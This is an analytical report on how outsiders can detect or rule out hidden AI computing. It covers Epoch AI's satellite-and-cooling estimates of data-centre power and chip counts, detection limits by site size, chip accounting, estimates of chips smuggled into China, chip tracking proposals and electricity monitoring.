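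Epoch AI begins with a list of candidate sites, most of them drawn from news reports, company announcements, social media, other databases and its own earlier research. It finds some by accident. While looking for one of Meta's sites in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

If a report gives only a county, the researchers search images of the county by eye, using free low-resolution ones to find cleared land and sharper ones to examine the buildings. They found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, this way and confirmed it by comparing it with an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. If the search fails, they use AI tools to look for an address in documents such as building permits. Permits can also list the number and capacity of the backup generators, because diesel engines pollute the air and normally need approval.

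The next step is to identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, which Epoch AI built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, uses features such as the number and diameter of the fans to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas convert the result into electrical power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

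total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the maximum power of the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's maximum power divided by the IT power. Unless it has better information, the institute assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for everyone else.

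At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or 211.7 MW by the industry's standard conversion. Cooling capacity lies somewhere between IT power and total facility power. If total facility power is 1.2 times IT power, the towers can support between 175 and 210 MW of IT power.

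A third formula gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead here covers the rest of the computing equipment, such as memory and networking. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined figure of 1.74. A hypothetical 1,000-watt chip would need 1,740 watts in all, so 175 MW would supply about 100,000 such chips. If each did twice the work of an H100, the building would hold the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s.

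The least certain part of this last step is the type of chip, which photographs of the roof cannot show. Sometimes the company has disclosed it. Otherwise the institute infers it from the chips the owner had recently acquired, assuming that they go into service about three months after sale. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists, has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while Horinger, which uses Huawei's own chips, has about 480. An analyst who estimated 170 MW of IT power but did not know the owner could therefore defend any figure from about 81,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents.

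### How accurate the estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling system's real capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the system. The errors seem to be smaller in practice. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference value, the model's predictions were 77 to 118 per cent of that value. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using this reference data, so that range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is.

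More usefully, the institute judges that estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. An estimate of 100 MW therefore means roughly 71 to 140 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside that range. This is accurate enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 10 MW one, but hardly enough to tell whether a site declared at 100 MW is really 120 MW.

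Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error of the same kind.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI compared six estimates drawn from reported power capacity, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ran from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

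### What the coverage figures mean

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 sites in the United States. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers worldwide had received, which the institute gave as about 15 per cent. People often quote this figure, and it is easy to read backwards. It is the share of AI computing that Epoch AI had located, not the share that was hidden. The other 85 per cent was not necessarily hidden either, since the project had started with a few of the largest American sites. (Koopmanschap and Barten attach the same percentage to a total of 20.2 million chips, which is not the total that the institute used to calculate it.)

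Coverage has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated it at 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026. The latest estimate, for 3 December 2026, is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The list now has 99 sites, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts.

Most of the uncovered 54 per cent is probably missing from the database for reasons other than concealment. The database largely leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and favours large ones, although Epoch AI acknowledges that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Permits are also harder to find in some countries than in others. The 54 per cent is therefore a very poor estimate of how much AI computing anyone is hiding.

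The method's success is also weak evidence that it would work against a hidden project, because the owners of these sites mostly publicise them. An official ceremony marked the start of work at Horinger, and the estimates for the site draw on company disclosures and a local government announcement. A hidden site would have no press release, probably no public permit, and no known owner whose purchases could help analysts infer its chips. The images and the cooling model would still work, but analysts would need another way to find out where to look.

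FAS doubts that images alone can solve that problem. It thinks even very large data centres may look too generic for analysts to find without already knowing where they are. Buying images of a country the size of China just once would also cost around $144 million, even at $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price FAS gives. A government with its own satellites would not pay that price, but it would still need people to examine the images.

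### Clymer's classifier

Software could do some of the examining. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the two smallest was a university cluster. They don't give the total number of sites or the number of false alarms.

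Missing four out of four small sites is enough to show that the program has trouble with them, but four sites are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely. A program that caught half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. The true detection rate is therefore unlikely to be well above half, but it could easily be 20 or 30 per cent.

The strength of the evidence from the perfect score above 10 MW depends on the total number of attempts, which is missing. If there were ten attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), compared with about 3 per cent if there were a hundred.

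The 10 MW threshold is also imprecise. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range. Testing a classifier also requires knowing the right answers in advance, so the sample could only include data centres that somebody had already found.

The lack of a false-alarm rate is perhaps the biggest gap. A program that labelled every large building a data centre would also catch every site above 10 MW. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio or tell whether a large search would produce usable results. FAS considers automated detection still mostly conceptual, because it would need a great many training images and data centres are hard to tell from other industrial buildings. Clymer's result suggests that a program can recognise large data centres, but not that it could search a whole country.

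### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten analyse how detection changes as a site shrinks. The power figures below assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling outside the building | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large groups of cooling towers or chillers | Other big data centres and heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large chiller plant | Mostly at much larger buildings |
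| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small condensers beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary commercial buildings of every kind |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would stand out if it had a large cooling plant beside a small building. Cooling towers of this type only make economic sense above about 5 to 10 MW. In the American building survey used for the earlier cooling-tower example, 43 per cent of buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. The likelihood ratio for a cooling tower therefore falls from 30 at a small building to about 2 at a large one, so the towers would be weak evidence if the cluster occupied part of a big factory.

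A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents typically uses an air-cooled chiller. Central chillers serve 3 per cent of American commercial buildings, which together have 19 per cent of the floor space. The share of smaller buildings with cooling towers is at least as high, so rarity alone cannot explain why Koopmanschap and Barten find cooling towers anomalous and chillers unremarkable. The reason is probably that the cooling-tower figure includes small rooftop units that look nothing like a 10 MW plant, whereas a hospital's chillers look just like a data centre's. There are also many chillers to check, since 3 per cent of the several million commercial buildings in the United States is more than 100,000 sites.

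A facility as small as 100 H100-equivalents has no distinctive external features. The kind of packaged air-conditioning unit it needs is found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Photographs from aircraft or drones would show finer detail and the sides of the building, but not the inside, and a state can refuse to allow overflights. Electricity records might help where photographs fail, although other kinds of site can have similar records.

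Detection is not certain even for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if the operator is trying to hide them. They caution that their 10,000 figure rests on a single open study. That study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller sites escape it, since more effort might find them and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

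If the visible limit stays at 10 MW, more computing will also fit below it as chips become more efficient, because the amount of cooling equipment depends on power use. The Lake Mariner entry, for instance, lists 20,000 H100-equivalents at 16 MW of IT power, about 25 per cent more per megawatt than the table assumes.

### Underground sites and Beijing Military City

Building a data centre underground hides its halls, but the machines still need electricity and their heat must still be removed. Satellites might also detect the excavation. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss sensors that detect vibration from compressors and fans, noise or electromagnetic emissions. The sorting rule classes these traces as operational because running machines produce them. The sensors have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a known place but can't be used to search a whole country.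 An operator might defeat them by damping the vibrations, so detecting nothing is only weak evidence that no data centre is running there.

Analysts may have little evidence by which to judge a site, as a construction project near Beijing shows. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suggests that a military complex southwest of the capital could hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, was giving his personal opinion. Citing the Financial Times, he describes a high-security site of about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, with signs of underground construction.

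Webster argues that the military purpose would explain the guards, that the site has room for an enormous campus, and that a nearby lake could cool the machines and partly mask their heat. He says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review.

The evidence supports the claim that the complex exists, but not the further claim that part of it is a data centre. Guards, tunnels and a large area are typical of a hardened command centre, which Webster himself thinks the site probably is. These features are about as likely without a hidden AI project as with one, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

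The amount of land adds the least evidence. The 100 MW data centre at Ajman has a footprint of 100,000 square metres, or about 25 acres, and a great many places in China have that much room. Webster also points out that distance between sites slows training, which favours a single large campus. That is a reason to expect a hidden project to be big, but not to expect it at this particular complex.

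Seeing no computing equipment means different things above and below ground. A surface site with 100,000 H100s would need 130 MW of power and a cooling plant on the scale of Horinger's, which analysts identified from satellite images. If a specialist looked carefully and found nothing, that would be strong evidence against a surface site of that size, though a non-specialist's review would be weaker evidence.

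An underground data centre might discharge its heat into the lake instead. Removing 130 MW with water that warms by 10 °C takes about three cubic metres of water a second, so the operator would need large intakes and outlets. These might be visible during construction but hard to see afterwards, so failing to find them would lower the probability of an underground data centre only a little.

Webster adds that a government committed to a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence. It surely would, but the same argument applies to every other guarded complex in the country, so it doesn't make this one more suspicious. A substation much larger than a command centre needs would be a better reason to look again.

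### Who uses the building, and for what

Even complete knowledge of a site's exterior doesn't establish what the site is used for, because training a new model requires the same halls, substations and cooling towers as running models for customers. Vapour above a cooling tower may provide operational evidence that the machines are on, but it doesn't show which of these tasks they are running.

The user can be hard to identify too, even inside one corporate group. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and names Google as the owner of the chips. It lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", even though DeepMind is Google's own AI laboratory.

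## Resource-flow evidence: AI chips

AI chips are probably easier to trace than anything else a hidden project needs, because so few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. It also dominates the advanced packaging that joins logic to memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or quality. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Anyone with access to these five companies' records could estimate how many advanced AI chips exist, apart from those China makes for itself, but would find it harder to work out where the chips went.

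### From the factory to the rack

Each step in a chip's journey normally creates a business record, though most of these records stay with the companies concerned.

| Step | Record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A factory installs lithography machines | ASML's sales and servicing records | What the factory prints with them |
| TSMC makes the logic | Wafer orders and production logs | How many finished chips will work |
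| A packaging plant adds the memory | Memory deliveries and test results | Who will buy the chip |
| The designer, such as Nvidia, sells it | Invoices and reported revenue | Who will run it |
| An assembler builds it into a server | Serial numbers and invoices | Whether the buyer will keep it |
| The server crosses a border | Customs declaration, sometimes an export licence | Where it goes after arrival |
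| An operator installs it | Delivery receipt and site inventory | What it does, and whether it stays |

Outsiders can use records from one step of the chip supply chain to check estimates for another. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing the components needed for its estimated chip sales with industry estimates of component supply. Export rules can also help outsiders estimate production. A US rule of January 2026 caps China's purchases of the H200, a successor to the H100, at half of the model's cumulative American sales. When Bloomberg reported that up to a million H200s could go to China, Epoch AI inferred that American sales totalled about two million.

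The records become less informative after the first sale. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers the hardware, but the customer is often a server assembler, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, and weeks or months may pass before anyone installs the chips. Nvidia inspects some large orders. A broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million purchase for a Chinese appliance company, which was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit to check the installation. Epoch AI still includes William's 2,400 chips in its list of alleged smuggling. Such an inspection can confirm that chips are in the racks, but the buyer may still have had no right to them.

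### Chip accounting

Chip accounting compares the number of chips made with the number that analysts can match to an owner:

chips produced − chips traced to an owner − chips scrapped = chips unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten take the figures for this balance from Epoch AI. They appear to describe the stock at the end of 2025.

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 |
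| Scrapped | No estimate, probably small |
| Remainder | 4.5 |
| – Chinese customers | 1.12 |
| – Other owners | 3.36 |

Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures as numbers of chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total near 20 million. For newer chips, the number of H100-equivalents is much larger than the number of chips. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, owned about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, or 852,000 H100-equivalents.

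The 15.7 million appears to be the combined holding of seven companies. Epoch AI puts the share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent, or about 14.3 million. Adding CoreWeave's 852,000 and about 550,000 at xAI gives 15.7 million.

"Produced" is also slightly misleading, because Epoch AI counts chips that designers have delivered. The balance therefore leaves out Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30 per cent of a recent quarter's sales. An inspector trying to account for every chip in existence would have to add it.

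The lack of a figure for scrapped chips probably makes little difference so far, because most of the stock is recent. The A100s (the model before the H100) that Nvidia sold in early 2022 equalled about 47,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Scrapping all of them would reduce the remainder by about 1 per cent at most. The figure will matter more as the large purchases of 2024 and 2025 age. An agreement would then need proof that owners had destroyed the chips, because a chip listed as scrapped could still be running.

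The stock has grown a lot since the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that rate has held for long enough, the total stock doubles about as fast and would be near 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, but Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter. If "other owners" still had a 17 per cent share, they would now hold nearly 7 million.

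Epoch AI has also begun to use customs records to estimate where chips are. It finds that 72 per cent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Its earlier estimate, that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, measured ownership rather than location and probably covers a different period, so the difference between the two figures is not an estimate of smuggled chips.

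### Why untraced does not mean hidden

Most of the 3.36 million probably belong to companies with nothing to hide. Epoch AI thinks that dozens of smaller cloud companies may together own most of the Nvidia chips in this group. National AI projects, often run by the same kind of company, are another large category. Nvidia attributes 15 per cent of its 2025 data-centre revenue to them and names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations. The group also includes Tesla, which disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents to its investors. Epoch AI files these under "Other" to keep its charts simple.

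The way Epoch AI calculates the balance is another reason for caution. For most of the big owners' Nvidia chips, it divides up Nvidia's revenue using Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. It does not count the chips in each company's data centres and compare the total with factory records. The remainder is therefore the part of the market that Epoch AI has not allocated to a big buyer, rather than chips that someone has looked for and failed to find.

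This also changes how an error in the total affects the remainder. Suppose the true total is 10 per cent higher than the estimate. If the known owners hold fixed shares of the total, the remainder also rises by 10 per cent, from 4.5 to about 5 million. But if inspectors had counted the known owners' 15.7 million independently, the remainder would absorb the whole error of 2 million and rise by 45 per cent. A treaty inspectorate would want that kind of count, so it would need much better production figures than the public has. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

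Bookkeeping mistakes can greatly inflate the count of untraced chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the institute corrected its failure to properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", the category for untraced chips. The mistake had added around 1 million H100-equivalents to the category, about 5 per cent of the world total. Anyone who assumed that untraced chips were hidden would have overestimated the hidden stock by that amount.

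The balance can still limit the size of a hidden stock. If the traced chips are with their owners, any hidden ones must be among the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the 4.5 million and leave on the order of a million untraced, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents in one place would draw about 1,000 MW, and satellites would very likely detect the site. But the same chips could also be in a hundred clusters of 10,000 or spread among thousands of ordinary businesses, and the balance cannot distinguish these cases. The bound is also very loose, since a million H100s could complete about a hundred runs of 10^25 operations in a month.

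The bound covers only chips outside the accounts, so a company on the list of known owners could still use some of its chips for an undeclared project. Epoch AI also assumes that smugglers did not get their chips from the biggest owners. If they did, the traced total is too high, which makes the bound too low.

### How many chips smugglers brought into China

The smuggling of restricted chips into China is a practical test of how well outsiders can trace them. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled through 2025 in two ways, one based on how chips left the legal supply chain and the other on the market for them inside China.

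The diversion estimate starts with a list of public allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, excluding attempts that Epoch AI knows failed. The list covers about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for roughly nine-tenths of that computing capacity, one concerning employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and the other concerning Megaspeed.

Epoch AI then lowers this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated. It assumes that the reporting is about 80 per cent accurate, and it allows separately for doubts about the big cases. It also raises the total because much smuggling presumably never becomes public. It assumes that the known cases are only about 25 per cent of all smuggling, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

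A rough calculation with middle values counts three-quarters of the Supermicro allegation, half of the Megaspeed allegation and all the smaller ones, which gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 0.8 and dividing by a detection rate of 0.25 gives about 610,000. The detection rate affects the result most, and it is close to a guess. At 10 per cent the result would be 1.5 million, and at 80 per cent it would be 190,000. Epoch AI's main text gives this range of 10 to 80 per cent, but one of its notes gives 10 to 60.

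The resale estimate is the number of sellers in China multiplied by the number of chips each one sells. Selling the chips is legal there, so sellers advertise and some talk to reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and contacted 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Typical values within these ranges, 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, would give 120,000 chips for the year, though a few very large sellers could raise that considerably.

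Chip smuggling seems to have been especially heavy between April and July 2025, while the H20 was unavailable. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in those months, almost $400 million of them through one company, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI allows for much larger sellers in that period. It also scales up its estimate, assuming that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through sellers of this kind and that buyers arrange the rest privately.

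Buyers also leave some records. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, an American research organisation that investigates illicit networks, examines procurement contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, often as part of much larger orders. The contracts are good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, but 56 chips are far too few to indicate the total. This is only weak evidence of hidden AI development, because the stated purposes include medical AI and managing communications, and C4ADS's concern about military links rests mostly on the institutions' other connections.

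Epoch AI combines the many uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives the interval.

| Estimate | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
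| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined figure gives more weight to diversion, because indictments contain specific quantities. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's capacity. The estimate rises from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

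### Why two routes are better than one

Every successfully smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so the diversion and resale methods estimate the same quantity. Adding their results would count each chip twice. The methods depend on different guesses, so if Epoch AI is badly wrong about how often investigators detect smuggling, the diversion estimate will be wrong but the resale estimate will not change. The medians differ by only about a third, which is somewhat reassuring, but both intervals are so wide that much larger differences would also have looked like agreement.

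The benefit depends on how far the two estimates share their errors. Each of Epoch AI's intervals extends by a factor of about 3 above and below its median. For two equally uncertain estimates averaged on a multiplicative scale, the factor becomes approximately:

3^√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The factor falls from 3 to 2.2 if the errors are unrelated, but only to 2.6 if their correlation is 0.5. It stays at 3 if the errors are identical, because the second estimate adds no information.

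Epoch AI's combined interval extends by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, which is close to what unrelated errors would give. It is probably too narrow, because five cases appear in both lists of evidence, both lists rely on some of the same journalism, and the Supermicro indictment may cover some of the chips that the Financial Times described. The combined lower bound of 290,000, which is higher than either route gives separately, is therefore somewhat doubtful.

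Other published estimates add only limited confirmation because they are not fully independent. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on their method, so a mistake in their assumptions could affect all three estimates.

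ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power in two ways. One article counts the chips that China could have acquired by every possible means, while a companion piece works backwards from the computing needed to train and run Chinese models. Missing some smuggled chips would lower the first estimate but not the second. If the second were much higher, uncounted chips could explain the gap, but so could chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

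### Megaspeed's missing chips

The allegation against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, depends on comparing the chips it imported with those catalogued at its sites. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips uncatalogued, mostly the newer B200 model, equivalent to 111,000 H100s.

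If both figures are accurate and cover the same period, around 50,000 chips were not at the sites in Nvidia's catalogue. Neither record shows where they were. Smugglers may have taken them to China, but they could also have been in storage, on their way to a data centre, or with a lawful buyer in another country. A catalogue made a few months before the last imports would also produce a gap, even if no chips were missing.

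Megaspeed's chief executive has drawn scrutiny for close ties to China, but those ties do little to show whether the company's chips went there. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips that stay outside China, with some restrictions on the user and the purpose, so a company that rents out chips in Malaysia could have Chinese connections through legal rentals alone. Epoch AI's simulation assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips reached China. Matching the serial numbers of imported chips with those in the racks would narrow that range considerably.

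### What prosecutors have alleged

The Supermicro case is larger, and its evidence extends to where the servers went. The US Department of Justice has indicted several of the company's employees over $2.5 billion of servers sold to a pass-through company, which appears to be unconnected with Megaspeed. Prosecutors allege that the buyer could not store or use so many servers and that most of them went on to China through brokers. The mismatch between orders and storage space is useful evidence because an investigator can notice it without tracking any chips. It suggests that the buyer was not the final user, but only the evidence about the brokers indicates that the servers went to China.

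The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes the true amount lies between $1.25 billion and the full $2.5 billion. It gives the case more credence than the Megaspeed allegation because it regards an indictment as stronger evidence than investigative reporting. But an indictment is an accusation, and prosecutors have yet to prove most of the claims on Epoch AI's list in court.

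Better-proven cases can involve far fewer chips. Epoch AI's figure for a company called Hao Global comes from a plea deal, but it covers only 1,776 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the alleged total. Cases also take a long time to become public. The US Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the pass-through company long before the indictment appeared. A lack of public cases from the past year is therefore poor evidence that smuggling has stopped.

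### Tracking chips instead of searching for sites

Scher and Thiergart argue that an international agreement should focus on tracking chips, partly because the relevant sites may be too small to find. Each 5,000-chip cluster in a distributed training run would draw only around 6 MW, below the 10 MW at which satellite searches become reliable. Hundreds of existing data centres have more than enough power to run one of these clusters.

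They also point out that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. A duty to declare every data centre above 5 MW would cover some that run classified government networks, and states might refuse to let inspectors into those. It would also cover many irrelevant buildings, because more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI when they wrote. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, so inspectors could monitor production much more easily than they could search a country.

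Scher and Thiergart propose establishing where the chips are at one point in time and then tracking them. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Future chips could instead report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange messages with servers in known places. This might reveal only the general area, and it would fail if somebody extracted the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data centre construction, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

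Tracking cannot cover existing chips until somebody has located them. If the total stock kept doubling every nine months, the chips that predate tracking would be half of it after nine months and about 6 per cent after three years. But a hidden stock of fixed size could train better and better models until the chips wore out, because algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI performance to about a third each year, so that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Hidden chips are therefore a serious problem for an agreement that forbids a particular level of capability. They matter less if the aim is only to keep a violator from overtaking everyone else, since the others would have the better algorithms too and far more chips.

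New chips could also come from factories outside the tracking system. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that factories for frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to build covertly. A known factory that refuses inspectors is a more immediate problem. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance, and outsiders can only estimate how many chips it makes.

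Definitions of an AI chip that exclude gaming cards leave a further gap. One tender that C4ADS found, from Shanghai Maritime University, was for two data-centre chips and ten gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis, and Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers. If distributed training ever made it practical to pool large numbers of gaming cards, even a complete register of AI chips would not include them. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblowers or intelligence services would probably notice an attempt on that scale.

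## Resource-flow evidence: electricity, equipment and money

The utilities, equipment makers and banks that deal with a hidden AI project keep records of it. Factories, hospitals and ordinary data centres leave very similar records, so the hard part is usually telling which ones belong to the project.

### From chips to megawatts

Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s works out to 1,300 watts per chip. The chip itself draws only 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. Most of the rest goes to other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and fans.

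Scher and Thiergart cite the datasheet of an Nvidia server, so their figure probably leaves out the cooling of the building. Multiplying by Epoch AI's two usual values for peak PUE, 1.2 and 1.4, gives a total for the whole site:

100,000 chips × 1.3 kW × 1.2 = 156 MW

100,000 chips × 1.3 kW × 1.4 = 182 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so estimates for 10,000 of them range from 10 to 13 MW, excluding cooling.

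Newer chips need less power for the same work. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. If that trend holds, 100,000 H100-equivalents need 130 MW divided by 1.6 for each year by which the chips are newer than the H100:

| Chips newer than the H100 by | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 0 years | 130 MW |
| 1 year | 81 MW |
| 2 years | 51 MW |
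| 3 years | 32 MW |

Real sites can be far from the trend. According to Epoch AI's figures, this much computing takes 85 MW of IT power at Colossus 2 and 208 MW at Huawei's Horinger site, although Colossus 2's chips are roughly two years newer than the H100.

### What electricity records show, and who holds them

The utility that supplies a site normally holds its meter readings. It may also hold an application for a grid connection, often filed long before any chips arrive, that gives the maximum load and the date the customer wants it. The high-voltage network operator knows how much power flows to each large substation. A government can usually demand these records at home but not abroad, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider the need for a utility's cooperation a serious limit on monitoring a rival. Wasil and colleagues mention obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that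 measure activity on the grid as alternatives.

Even monthly readings can date a project fairly accurately. Suppose a site uses 0.2 gigawatt-hours a month for a year, 3 the next month, and a steady 9.4 after that. The last figure is a continuous load of about 13 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s if the readings cover only the servers. The analyst can also tell from the jump, to within a month or so, when most of the machines started.

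The draft agreement suggests that states might share electricity data fairly readily, because the data is less sensitive than most intelligence. It rates electricity monitoring as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and gives it no role at 1,000 or below. It rates the method as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory, even for the larger clusters, presumably because such a government can require owners to report their chips. However, a state that runs a secret project may also control the utility, so the data it shares needs some independent check.

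One such check would compare the power entering a region with the consumption of its known customers. Economists have used gaps between China's reported growth and its energy consumption to argue that the growth figures were exaggerated, and Wasil and colleagues propose applying the same principle to data centres. But if a region uses 1,000 MW and the figures are accurate to within 1 per cent, the margin of error could hide a 10 MW cluster, so the comparison would work much better for one substation than for a province.

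Inspectors at a declared data centre can compare its actual power draw with the draw expected from the declared chips, a method Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. Suppose the operator declares 10,000 H100s, which would draw at most 13 MW with their servers. If the measured draw is 18 MW, at least 5 MW is unexplained, enough for about 3,800 more H100s. A reading of 13 MW or less does not rule out undeclared chips, because if the declared chips average only 70 per cent of their maximum power, another 3,000 could run on the remainder. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method becomes difficult at sites that mix old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary processors.

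### Who else uses this much power

Many other sites draw 10 MW day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, with 70 per cent confidence, that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 MW. Pilz and Heim thought this was probably too low, because their data missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves.

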